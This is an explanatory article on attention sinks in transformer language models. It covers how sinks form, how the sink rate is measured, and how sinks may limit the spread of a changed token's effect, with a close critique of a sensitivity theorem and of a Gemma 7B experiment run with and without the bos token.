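# How attention sink tokens affect the spread of perturbations through transformers

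## What is an attention sink, and how can changing one token affect the others?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a language model's attention although it carries little meaning. In most models it is the first token. Sinks appear in transformers, the neural network design behind most large language models. A transformer passes information from each token to the tokens after it, so changing one word in a prompt alters the internal vectors of many others. Researchers still disagree about why sinks form, but one explanation is that they may limit how strongly such a change spreads.

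### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence (bos) token in front of every input. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA and Mistral models do this while Qwen and Pythia do not.

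The model first looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then updates every token's vector, and the result is the token's representation at that layer. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in every sentence, but after some layers its representation can differ depending on whether the text is about rivers or money.

Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes a vector and adds it to the token's current vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It consists of the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. What one block adds stays there unless a later one cancels it. A block can also leave a token almost unchanged by adding a vector close to zero. Researchers call such an output a no-op.

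### One attention head, step by step

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Each head uses its own learned matrices to turn the representation $x_i$ of each token into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query encodes what would be relevant to token $i$, the key encodes what the token offers for queries to match, and the value encodes what the token contributes when a query matches its key.

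The head then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors in coordinates, gives a score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights, and the head's result for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

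$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(s_{iw})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Another learned matrix maps $z_i$ back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to token $i$'s representation.

Both sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In practice, the model sets the later scores to minus infinity, so their exponentials are zero. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy the answer. The first token can attend only to itself, so its representation at every layer depends only on its own embedding, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. A bos token in first position therefore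 has the same representation at any given layer in every prompt.

Next comes the feed-forward block, a small network that processes each position separately. It can transform what a token has received but cannot take in information from another token. Attention is therefore the only route between tokens, and Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) start their account of sinks from this point in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* After the last layer, the model turns the final token's representation into probabilities for the next token.

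### Following one changed word through two layers

A perturbation is a small change to part of the input while the rest stays fixed. For example, suppose the input is a bos token followed by "The river bank was closed", with each word as one token. Replacing "river" with "savings" is a perturbation.

The bos token and "The" come before the changed word, so their representations stay the same at every layer. Position 3 holds a different vector from the start. Suppose that a head in layer 1 gives position 3 a weight of 0.4 at "bank". Two fifths of what that head adds to "bank" now comes from the value of "savings" instead of the value of "river". The new word also has a different key, so its score changes, and the weights on all the other tokens shift a little because the weights have to sum to one. The token "closed", at position 6, gives position 3 almost no weight in this layer, so its representation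 hardly changes.

In layer 2, a head at "closed" gives "bank" a weight of 0.3. Because "bank" has already changed, "closed" changes too, even though it never attended to the replaced word. If we ignore the effects of the matrices and feed-forward blocks along the way, this route carries a share of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the change.

This is one of four routes from position 3 to position 6 in two layers. The change can also go through "was", or go directly to "closed" in either layer and stay in the residual stream during the other. The number of routes grows quickly with depth, and a 32-layer model has 5,984 between the same two positions. The total change that reaches position 6 depends on the weights along all of these routes, and therefore on where heads usually put their attention.

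### Null attention, no-ops and sinks

Attention heads put much of their attention on the first token. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, noticed that many heads of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, put all their attention there, apparently when the linguistic feature a head responds to was missing from the text. Vig called this a "null pattern" and suggested giving the model a dedicated null position. The same year Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that the small version of GPT-2 put 57% of its attention on the first token on average, and more than 97% in some heads. They named this null attention and excluded it from their statistics as uninformative.

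BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions and has no causal mask, shows a similar pattern at a different token. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The separator usually occurred twice in 128 tokens, so it would have received about 1/64 of the attention if attention were even. One head connected direct objects with their verbs but mostly attended to the separator at words that were not nouns. Clark and colleagues also computed how much changing the attention weight on the separator would change the model's output, and found very little effect from layer 5 on. They tentatively concluded that the separator serves as a no-op for heads whose function does not apply.

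The current name comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who encountered the phenomenon while trying to run models on endless text. A survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Attention Sink in Transformers*, adds the condition that a sink must receive high attention despite having little to contribute. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the previous word may be doing something useful with it, so high attention alone does not make that word a sink. Full stops and line breaks are sometimes sinks, but the first token is by far the most common one, including in recent systems (see, for example, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, 2026).

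### Why the attention has to go somewhere

Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to softmax. Exponentials are never zero and the weights must sum to one, so a head always has to put its attention somewhere, even when no token is relevant. For example, the direct-object head may be processing a word that is not an object. If it gives 100 tokens equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream, which is not the same as adding nothing. To add almost nothing, the head can put nearly all its weight on one token whose value vector is close to zero, and sinks do tend to have small value vectors. The sink needs only a modest score for this. Against 100 other tokens with a score of 0, a score of about 6.8 gives it 90% of the weight.

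In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that, for one simple task, a head cannot avoid a sink by making all the value vectors small. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. The head needs the content in ordinary tokens' values at the trigger, so it cannot shrink those values to zero to get a zero output elsewhere. A one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore, with high probability, put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. For models with more layers, the proof shows only that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some such position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink, using attention weights that need not sum to one.

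The theorem covers a toy task, but experiments with models trained on real text support it. Gu and colleagues trained small language models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, in which a sigmoid function computes each attention weight separately. When the weights could sum to any value, only 0.44% of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average (after rescaling the weights for this measurement). When the sigmoid weights had to sum to one, 30.24% of heads did. The constraint therefore strongly affects how many heads form sinks, though other factors may also contribute.

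Xiao and colleagues argue that the sink forms on the first token because every later token can attend to it, which makes it the easiest one for the model to learn to use. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, Llama-2-13B still attended heavily to the line breaks, so the meaning of the tokens seems to matter little. Gu and colleagues moved the sink to the second or third position by training models with one fixed token always in that position.

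### Measuring sinks

A large model has thousands of heads, and nobody can inspect them all by eye. Gu and colleagues proposed the measure that most later work uses, the sink rate. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, take the attention that each of the $T$ tokens in an input gives to the first token, and average it. Then count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar\alpha^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\bar\alpha^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\right].$$

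Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A sink rate of 60% means that 60% of heads pass the threshold.

The threshold is a convention. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best one. They chose 0.3 because it was strict enough and not too sensitive to input length, and they advised keeping that length fixed because the rate tends to fall as inputs grow. Later work has kept this value, and *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses it even for a different kind of architecture. But Barbero and colleagues switched to 0.8 when they compared the LLaMA 3.1 models. They report a sink rate of 45.97% for LLaMA 3.1 8B, while Peng and colleagues report 93.69% at 0.3. A head with an average of 0.5 counts only toward the second figure. The two teams also used different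 texts, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the effect of the threshold alone.

A sink rate is a share of heads, though it is easy to mistake for a share of attention. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in LLaMA 3.1 405B, the largest model in the family, falls on the bos token. The measurement they refer to is that 78.29% of the model's heads exceed the 0.8 threshold.

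The rate is also an average over layers, so it doesn't show which layers changed. When Peng and colleagues removed the bos token from the input of LLaMA 3.1 8B, the rate at 0.3 fell from 93.69% to 89.40%. With the first two layers excluded, it fell only from 95.39% to 95.35%, so nearly all of the effect was in those two layers.

### The claim about robustness

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens, which makes transformers "more robust to perturbations of prompts". Suppose that the heads at "bank" and "closed" each give 0.8 of their weight to the bos token. At most 0.2 is left for all the other tokens, so the route from the replaced word through "bank" to "closed" can carry at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, down from 0.12. The bos token itself passes on no trace of the change, because it comes before the replaced word and cannot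 attend to it.

That sentence combines a claim about vectors inside the model with one that readers may well take to be about the model's behaviour. But a representation may move a long way without changing the model's answer, or move only slightly and flip it.

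## How does a sink limit the spread in theory?

Barbero and colleagues support the claim about vectors with a theorem that puts an upper limit on how far a small change to one token's input vector can move another token's final representation. The limit is a sum over all routes between the two tokens, with each route weighted by the product of the attention weights along it, like the 0.4 × 0.3 in the river bank example. When a sink takes most of the attention, these products shrink and the limit falls. The argument is weaker for real models, because the proof treats the attention weights as constants, while changing a word in a real model also changes the weights, sometimes by a lot.

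### Sensitivity as a derivative

Let $x_i^{(0)}$ be the input vector of token $i$, and $x_j^{(L)}$ the representation of token $j$ after the last of $L$ layers. The sensitivity of token $j$ to token $i$ is the norm of a derivative:

$$S_{ji} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert .$$

Since both quantities are vectors, the derivative is a matrix, called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the output changes with one coordinate of the input. In LLaMA 3.1 8B the vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so each pair of tokens has almost 17 million entries. The norm reduces them to one number, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a small change. With a sensitivity of 0.5, moving the input vector by 0.01 moves the final representation by about 0.005 at most. If token $j$ comes before token $i$, the causal mask makes the sensitivity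 zero.

The measure comes from work on graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its vector from those of its neighbours. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (Lee, 2025) describes how researchers in that field used the Jacobian to study over-squashing, in which particular inputs lose influence when a network compresses many inputs into one vector. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) applied the analysis to language models with a single attention head. The 2025 theorem extends it to several heads.

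The 2024 paper treats low sensitivity as a defect. One of its motivating experiments gave Gemini 1.5, a Google model, a long row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At around 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". A small $S_{ji}$ is therefore not always good. Barely reacting to a replaced word makes a model robust to typing errors, but it is a mistake when the new word changes the meaning, as "not" does.

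### The bound, step by step

The chain rule splits the derivative into layers. For two layers, with token 2 perturbed and token 5 read, it gives

$$\frac{\partial x_5^{(2)}}{\partial x_2^{(0)}} = \sum_{k=2}^{5} \frac{\partial x_5^{(2)}}{\partial x_k^{(1)}}\;\frac{\partial x_k^{(1)}}{\partial x_2^{(0)}} .$$

Each term is one route, from token 2 to token $k$ in the first layer and from token $k$ to token 5 in the second. A deeper model also has one term per route, and each term has one factor per layer. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. A limit for each layer therefore gives a limit for the whole model.

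Within one layer, let $y_j$ be token $j$'s vector after the attention block and $x'_j$ its vector after the feed-forward block $\psi$:

$$y_j = x_j + \sum_h \sum_{k \le j} \alpha^{h}_{jk}\, M_h\, x_k , \qquad x'_j = y_j + \psi(y_j).$$

Here $\alpha^h_{jk}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $k$ in head $h$, and $M_h$ combines the head's value matrix with its share of the output matrix. Barbero and colleagues now hold the weights fixed. Moving $x_i$ then changes $y_j$ only through the term with $k = i$ in each head, plus the residual stream if $i$ and $j$ are the same token. If $m$ is an upper limit on the norms of the matrices $M_h$, this means

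$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le m \sum_h \alpha^h_{ji} + \delta_{ji},$$

where $\delta_{ji}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The feed-forward block multiplies the change by at most $1 + K$, where $K$ is its Lipschitz constant: the smallest number such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $K$ times that distance.

The last step gathers the factors $m$ and $1 + K$ of all layers into a single constant $C$ per layer. The result is their Theorem 3.2:

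$$S_{ji} \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j\,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1 i}, \qquad \bar\alpha_{ji} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ji} + \delta_{ji}.$$

The published theorem has $\delta_{ji}/H$ where this formula has $\delta_{ji}$, with $H$ the number of heads. The proof adds $\delta_{ji}/H$ once for each head, which gives $\delta_{ji}$. Only the proof's version can be right, because the published one fails for a layer whose blocks add nothing and so leave every representation unchanged. Each token's sensitivity to itself is then exactly 1, but with 32 heads and almost no attention from a token to itself, the published statement would cap it at about 1/32.

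Gathering the constants into a common factor $m$ also requires $m$ to be at least 1, a condition the paper doesn't mention. The residual stream carries a token's own change at full strength whatever the weight matrices are, so factoring out an $m$ of 0.5 would wrongly halve that part. If $m$ is below 1, one can use 1 in its place. These repairs are easy and don't change the role of the attention weights.

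The proof also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before each block. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation by the largest learned gain divided by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. When $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, a common choice, the bound is about 316 times the largest gain. The factor for a typical vector is far smaller, but a constant that covers every possible input would be very large.

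### Five tokens and two layers

To see what the sum does, suppose a two-layer model with one head per layer processes five tokens, and all constants are 1. We want to know how much of a change to token 2 can reach token 5.

With even attention, each token gives equal weight to itself and to every earlier token, so token 5 gives 0.2 to each of tokens 1 to 5. In the version with a sink, every token after the first gives 0.8 of its attention to token 1 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the tokens from 2 up to itself, so token 5 gives only 0.05 to each of tokens 2 to 5.

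| Route from token 2 to token 5 | Even attention | With a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2, then moves to 5 | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.300 | 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.060 |
| Through 3 | 0.333 × 0.2 = 0.067 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| Through 4 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.050 | 0.067 × 0.05 = 0.003 |
| Moves to 5, then stays | 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.240 | 0.05 × 1.05 = 0.053 |
| Sum | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The factors above 1 come from steps where the change stays at the same token, and each equals 1 for the residual stream plus the token's attention to itself.

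The sink lowers the limit by a factor of about 5.4. It has the strongest effect on routes that use attention twice, which together fall from 0.257 to 0.021, a factor of 12. Routes that use attention once and the residual stream once fall from 0.4 to 0.1. With eight layers instead of two, the sums are about 37 without the sink and 1.4 with it, so the ratio grows to 26.

A sink redistributes the path weights without changing their total. In each layer, a token's attention weights sum to 1 and its residual stream adds another 1, so over two layers the path weights from all five tokens to token 5 always sum to 4. With the sink at token 1, the combined weight of tokens 2, 3 and 4 drops from 1.70 to 0.34, while the weight of token 1 rises from 0.86 to 2.56. Judged by the bound alone, perturbing a sink could therefore have a large effect on later tokens.

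For many models this danger is hypothetical, because the sink is a bos token that edits to the prompt can't change. It matters more for models without a bos token, where the first word of the prompt may be the sink. The bound also doesn't account for the sink's very small value vector, which offsets at least part of the large path weight.

Even without a sink, the first token has an advantage because earlier tokens have more routes forward. Under even attention, the sums for tokens 1 to 4 are 0.86, 0.66, 0.56 and 0.49. Barbero, Banino and colleagues pointed this out in 2024. The advantage also grows with depth. After eight layers, token 1 accounts for 76% of all path weight with even attention and 98% with the sink.

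### What changes when the weights can change

Barbero and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the effect of a changed key on the attention weights. Including it would require differentiating through the softmax and would make the result hard to read. But for a token before the one being read, the missing term is short enough to derive here.

Take one head with output $z_j = \sum_k \alpha_{jk} v_k$, and let $s_{ji}$ be the score that token $j$ gives to an earlier token $i$. The derivative of softmax is

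$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{jk}}{\partial s_{ji}} = \alpha_{jk}\,(\delta_{ki} - \alpha_{ji}).$$

Raising the score of token $i$ thus raises its own weight at the rate $\alpha_{ji}(1 - \alpha_{ji})$ and lowers all the others in proportion to their size. Multiplying by the value vectors and summing gives

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial s_{ji}} = \sum_k \alpha_{jk}\,(\delta_{ki} - \alpha_{ji})\, v_k = \alpha_{ji}\,(v_i - z_j).$$

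The full effect of a small change to token $i$ is therefore

$$dz_j = \underbrace{\alpha_{ji}\, dv_i}_{\text{value path}} + \underbrace{\alpha_{ji}\,(v_i - z_j)\, ds_{ji}}_{\text{key path}} .$$

Hankemeier and Schilling (2026) derived the same split for a model that forecasts road traffic in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*. They noted that the 2024 analysis of language models had covered only the value path and the residual stream.

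The key path can easily have a larger effect than the value path. Suppose a change moves $v_i$ by a tenth of its length and raises the score by 0.5, while the other tokens contribute little to $z_j$. If the attention weight $\alpha_{ji}$ is 0.05, the value path moves the output by 0.005 of the length of $v_i$ and the key path by about 0.025. So the theorem may leave out most of the effect. But both paths are multiplied by $\alpha_{ji}$, so a sink that takes attention away from token $i$ weakens both.

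A perturbation can also spread through queries. In the first layer, changing an earlier token does not change token $j$'s query. By the second layer, token $j$'s representation has changed, and so has its query, which can shift its attention among all tokens. The size of this effect depends on how much the keys and values vary together under the attention weights. If one token receives all the weight, there is no variation and the effect is zero. A corollary in *Echo* (2026), a paper on recall in sequence models, gives a precise version of this for highly concentrated attention.

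A sink with 0.8 of the attention still leaves a substantial query path. If all the other tokens had the same key and value, the query path would be proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.25 when the sink holds half the attention. With 0.99 on the sink, this factor would be about 0.01.

For very small changes, the theorem still mostly holds with these additions. Every step from one token to a different one still has the factor $\alpha_{ji}$, and the query path only enlarges the factor for staying in place. The constants become larger and depend on the input, but a change at an ordinary token still has to pass through a small attention weight to reach another token.

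### Replacing a word is not a small change

A derivative describes what happens when the input moves by a tiny amount. A different word has a different embedding, which may be far away, and softmax is exponential in the scores. If the score of a token with weight $\alpha$ rises by $\Delta$ while the other scores stay the same, its new weight is

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha\, e^{\Delta}}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\, e^{\Delta}} .$$

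The table applies this to the weight that token 5 gives to token 2 in the example above.

| Rise in score | New weight, even attention (before: 0.20) | New weight, with a sink (before: 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

With the sink, extrapolating from the derivative gives a new weight of 0.24 for a rise of 4. The actual weight is 0.74, and the sink's own weight falls from 0.80 to 0.22. The sink still limits moderate changes but gives almost no protection against a rise this large. It reduces the growth in weight from 0.20 to about 0.08 for a rise of 1, but only from 0.73 to 0.69 for a rise of 4.

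A rise of 4 is plausible because heads with strong sinks already have larger differences in score, such as the 6.8 in the earlier example of a sink among 100 other tokens. Such heads may also be prone to sudden switches. Barbero and colleagues describe one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that attends to the bos token by default but attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. An edit that puts an apostrophe there would switch the head's attention from bos to the apostrophe, however small the derivative was before the edit.

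In principle, one can handle large changes by following the derivative along the whole line from the old embedding to the new one, but the bound then has to hold at every point on that line. As the weight rises from 0.05 to 0.74, it passes through 0.5, where its rate of change is 0.25, about five times the rate at the start. A bound that uses only the attention pattern of the original prompt does not account for this increase.

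### Lipschitz bounds that include the softmax

Separate research bounds how much the output of an attention layer can change if any of its inputs change, taking the softmax into account. Most of this work predates the theorem on sinks, and it addresses a somewhat different question.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that over all possible inputs, there is no limit to how much dot-product self-attention can amplify a small change. The simplest case in their proof has tokens that are single numbers. A token at exactly 0 gives every token a score of 0, so it attends to all of them equally and outputs their average. If it moves slightly away from 0, its attention shifts towards some tokens and away from others, and its output changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the inputs. That variance is 1 if the other numbers lie evenly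 on either side of zero at distance 1, 10,000 if they lie at distance 100, and grows without limit as the distance increases.

Theorem 3.2 defines $C$ as the greatest Lipschitz constant of any layer, but a layer with softmax attention and unrestricted inputs has no finite Lipschitz constant. $C$ is finite in the proof only because the attention weights are fixed, which removes the softmax.

Real models don't have unrestricted inputs, since layer normalisation keeps the vectors that enter an attention block within some radius $R$. Under that restriction Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, found a finite limit for a head with a causal mask:

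$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\le\; \sqrt{3}\,\lVert V \rVert \left( \lVert A \rVert^2 R^4 (n+1) + n \right)^{1/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $V$ the value matrix and $A$ the product of the key and query matrices, scaled as in the scores. The limit grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes growth with sequence length and input size as the reason why no global constant exists.

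Castin and colleagues also computed the actual constants for passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constants grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so doubling the length of the text raised them by about 19%. On inputs that the team built to be as bad as possible, they grew at the $\sqrt{n}$ rate. In the trained GPT-2, they sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because the model's normalised vectors also got longer in longer texts. Of the models tested, only the trained GPT-2 is known for heavy attention to the first token, but the team didn't examine whether that played a part.

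In their theory, the Lipschitz constant comes close to its $\sqrt{n}$ limit when one token, the sink, attracts the attention of a constant fraction of all tokens. Suppose 80 out of 100 tokens attend only to token 1. If token 1's value moves by some distance, those 80 outputs move by the same distance, and the combined change is $\sqrt{80} \approx 8.9$ times as large. This agrees with the 2.56 in the five-token example. The Lipschitz constant measures the effect of the worst perturbation, which here is a change to the sink itself, so it can rise even while changes to every other token have less effect.

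Later bounds depend on how attention is distributed. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, showed that the norm of the softmax derivative is at most

$$p_1\,(1 - p_1 + p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the largest and second-largest attention weights of a token. The expression is small if one token has nearly all the weight, and also if many tokens share it evenly. They connect the first case with attention sinks, but cautiously, because a token can concentrate its attention without all tokens choosing the same target.

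An ordinary sink need not reduce the expression. In the five-token example, it equals 0.2 for token 5 both with even attention and with the sink. With 100 tokens, it is 0.01 for even attention and 0.16 for a sink with a weight of 0.8, so the sink makes the softmax more sensitive in this case.

Emadi measures the same derivative by how much attention can move in total when every score rises or falls by up to one small unit, and gets the opposite order. This total depends on how evenly the tokens can be split into two groups by weight. It is largest when each group can have half the weight, and for a sink with weight $1 - \kappa$ of at least one half, it is $4\kappa(1 - \kappa)$ of that maximum. A sink with a weight of 0.8 therefore has 64% of the maximum sensitivity, and one with a weight of 0.99 has 4%. If the largest weight is 0.3, at least 91% remains, so a head can easily pass the usual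 threshold for the sink rate while its softmax stays almost as sensitive as before.

The two results are compatible because they allow different changes to the scores. The norm that Yudin and colleagues use limits the combined size of all score changes, so when 100 scores change together, each can change only a little. Emadi's norm lets every score change by the full unit, which is closer to what happens when a token's query changes. When a single earlier word changes, only one score changes in the first layer, and the amount of attention that shifts is proportional to $\alpha_{ji}(1 - \alpha_{ji})$. This product is 0.16 with even attention in the five-token example and about 0.05 with the sink, so the sink helps against this kind of perturbation.

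Both teams also ran experiments. Emadi trained three GPT-2-type models with 774 million parameters for 2,000 steps. The average largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but in every layer sampled, at least half of the attention patterns kept 99.5% or more of the maximum sensitivity. A minority, with largest weights approaching 0.9, had become much less sensitive. These models were at the very start of training, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models with strong sinks.

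Yudin and colleagues trained image models with a penalty that pushes attention towards either extreme, nearly even or nearly all on one token. On CIFAR-100, a standard image classification test, accuracy under a strong attack that alters pixels slightly rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. The shape of the attention distribution therefore seems to affect robustness. But because the penalty can also make attention more even, the gain isn't evidence for sinks in particular.

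### How much an upper bound can show

A small upper bound, such as 0.001, shows that the sensitivity is small. But when the bound falls from 0.66 with even attention to 0.12 with the sink, the sensitivity may have fallen, stayed the same or risen. For example, it could have risen from 0.05 to 0.10 and stayed within both bounds.

In models of realistic size, the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee, even with a sink. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the attention weights of the 32 heads plus the residual stream sum to 33 per layer. Over 32 layers, the path weights from all tokens to the last one therefore sum to $33^{32}$, or about $4 \times 10^{48}$, even with all constants at 1. If every head gave 0.8 of its attention to the first token, the path weights from all the other tokens would still sum to $7.4^{32}$, or about $7 \times 10^{27}$, which is more than twenty orders of magnitude lower.

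Most of this excess arises because the proof treats every head and route as if it pushed the representation in the same direction, when many of their contributions point in different directions and partly cancel. The proof also assumes that each matrix amplifies a change by its maximum factor, although a given change may have almost no component in the direction that the matrix amplifies most. Lee notes that such Jacobian bounds are impractical at scale, so researchers on graph networks almost never use them directly and turn to simpler properties of the graph instead.

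Unlike a bound for all prompts, the sensitivity at a particular prompt can be measured. Castin and colleagues computed exact values for single attention layers by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the huge matrix, without writing the matrix out. Barbero and colleagues checked their prediction more directly by changing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B and comparing how far the representations moved with and without the bos token.

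## What happened when one word was changed in Gemma 7B, with and without the sink?

Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. The later tokens' representations in Gemma 7B changed much more when the input had no bos token, as their theorem had led them to expect. But Gemma works badly without its bos token, so the wider spread could come from that malfunction rather than from the missing sink itself. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison or published an experiment that separates the two explanations.

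### The Shakespeare experiment

Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B four times, on the original and the edited paragraph, each with and without a bos token in front. The edit doesn't change the number of tokens, so each later word keeps its position and can be compared directly between the two texts. For every token at every layer, they measured how much the representation differed between the original and the edited text.

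Two heat maps show the results, with about 160 tokens along one axis and the model's layers along the other. Both use the same colour scale, from 0 to roughly 1,600, and the map without bos shows much larger changes. The paper gives no average or ratio, so a reader can't tell from the colours alone whether the spread was twice as large without bos or ten times as large.

A scale that reaches 1,600 also suggests that the maps show distances between vectors without adjusting for the vectors' length. This matters because removing bos may change that length. If a vector of length 500 moves by 100 and a vector of length 1,000 moves by 200, both change by a fifth of their length. The second change looks twice as large on the heat map, but layer normalisation removes most of that difference before the next block processes the vector. Dividing each change by the length of the original vector would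 show whether this affected the result.

To illustrate the mechanism, Barbero and colleagues plotted the attention of four heads on a 17-token greeting. Without bos, these heads spread their attention much more evenly over the words. That fits the theory, but these are only four of Gemma 7B's 448 heads, and the greeting is a different text from the Shakespeare paragraph, so the plots don't show how much attention the later words gained in the main experiment. Attention could also even out because the model is malfunctioning. If queries and keys no longer match as they did in training, the scores may move closer together, and softmax then gives more even weights.

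Replacing "greatest" with "best" is a very mild edit, and a sink should help most with mild edits. Replacing "greatest" with "worst", or inserting a "not", might change some attention scores by several points, which could overwhelm the sink. Only one pair of prompts has been published, so it's also unclear how typical the result is of mild edits.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) provides some independent evidence that small changes stay local in intact models. It examines how typos affect probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. A typo sharply rotates the representation at the affected token, but the effect fades within a handful of tokens. This broadly agrees with the heat map for Gemma with bos. It doesn't identify the cause, since a change would also fade with distance if most heads attended mainly to nearby words.

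### Gemma does badly without bos

Users noticed Gemma's dependence on bos soon after they began testing it. In *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, smart-liu reported terrible benchmark scores for Gemma 7B from code that worked well for other models. The cause was a missing bos token, and after an update to the testing software the scores matched the published ones. In another Hugging Face discussion, *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, the team behind a public ranking of open models said that low scores for Gemma 2 were "most likely" caused by the same omission. These reports are informal, but the first concerns the same model as the Shakespeare experiment.

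Barbero and colleagues' training runs show how severe such damage can be. They trained language models of about 120 million parameters to test whether bos is special. Because training texts vary in length, developers usually pack several into one window of fixed size. With ordinary causal masking, a token can attend to everything earlier in the window, including the end of an unrelated document. Intra-document masking restricts it to its own document. The team trained models with each kind of masking and different uses of bos, then tested some of them with and without bos. The table gives the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 and the loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

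| Masking and use of bos in training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, no bos | text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Causal, bos always first | bos and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Causal, bos always first | text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Intra-document, no bos | text only | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document, bos not fixed | bos and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document, bos not fixed | text only | 50.24% | 2.68 |
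| Intra-document, bos always first | bos and text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document, bos always first | text only | 0.00% | 7.78 |

When a model had always seen bos as the first token, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The typical probability the model gave the correct next token fell from about 6.8% to about 0.05%. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

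Models that never saw bos in training put the sink on whatever token came first. With causal masking, the sink rate was almost the same whether that token was a special token (65.10%) or an ordinary word (65.15%). Barbero and colleagues describe these sinks as slightly weaker, which is fair for the 65% rates but understates the difference under intra-document masking, where the rate was 28%. All these models had almost the same loss when given the kind of input they were trained on, so a high sink rate isn't necessary for good predictions, at least at this size.

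Gemma seems to resemble the models trained with bos always first. If so, the heat map without bos shows how a change spreads through a model that can barely predict text.

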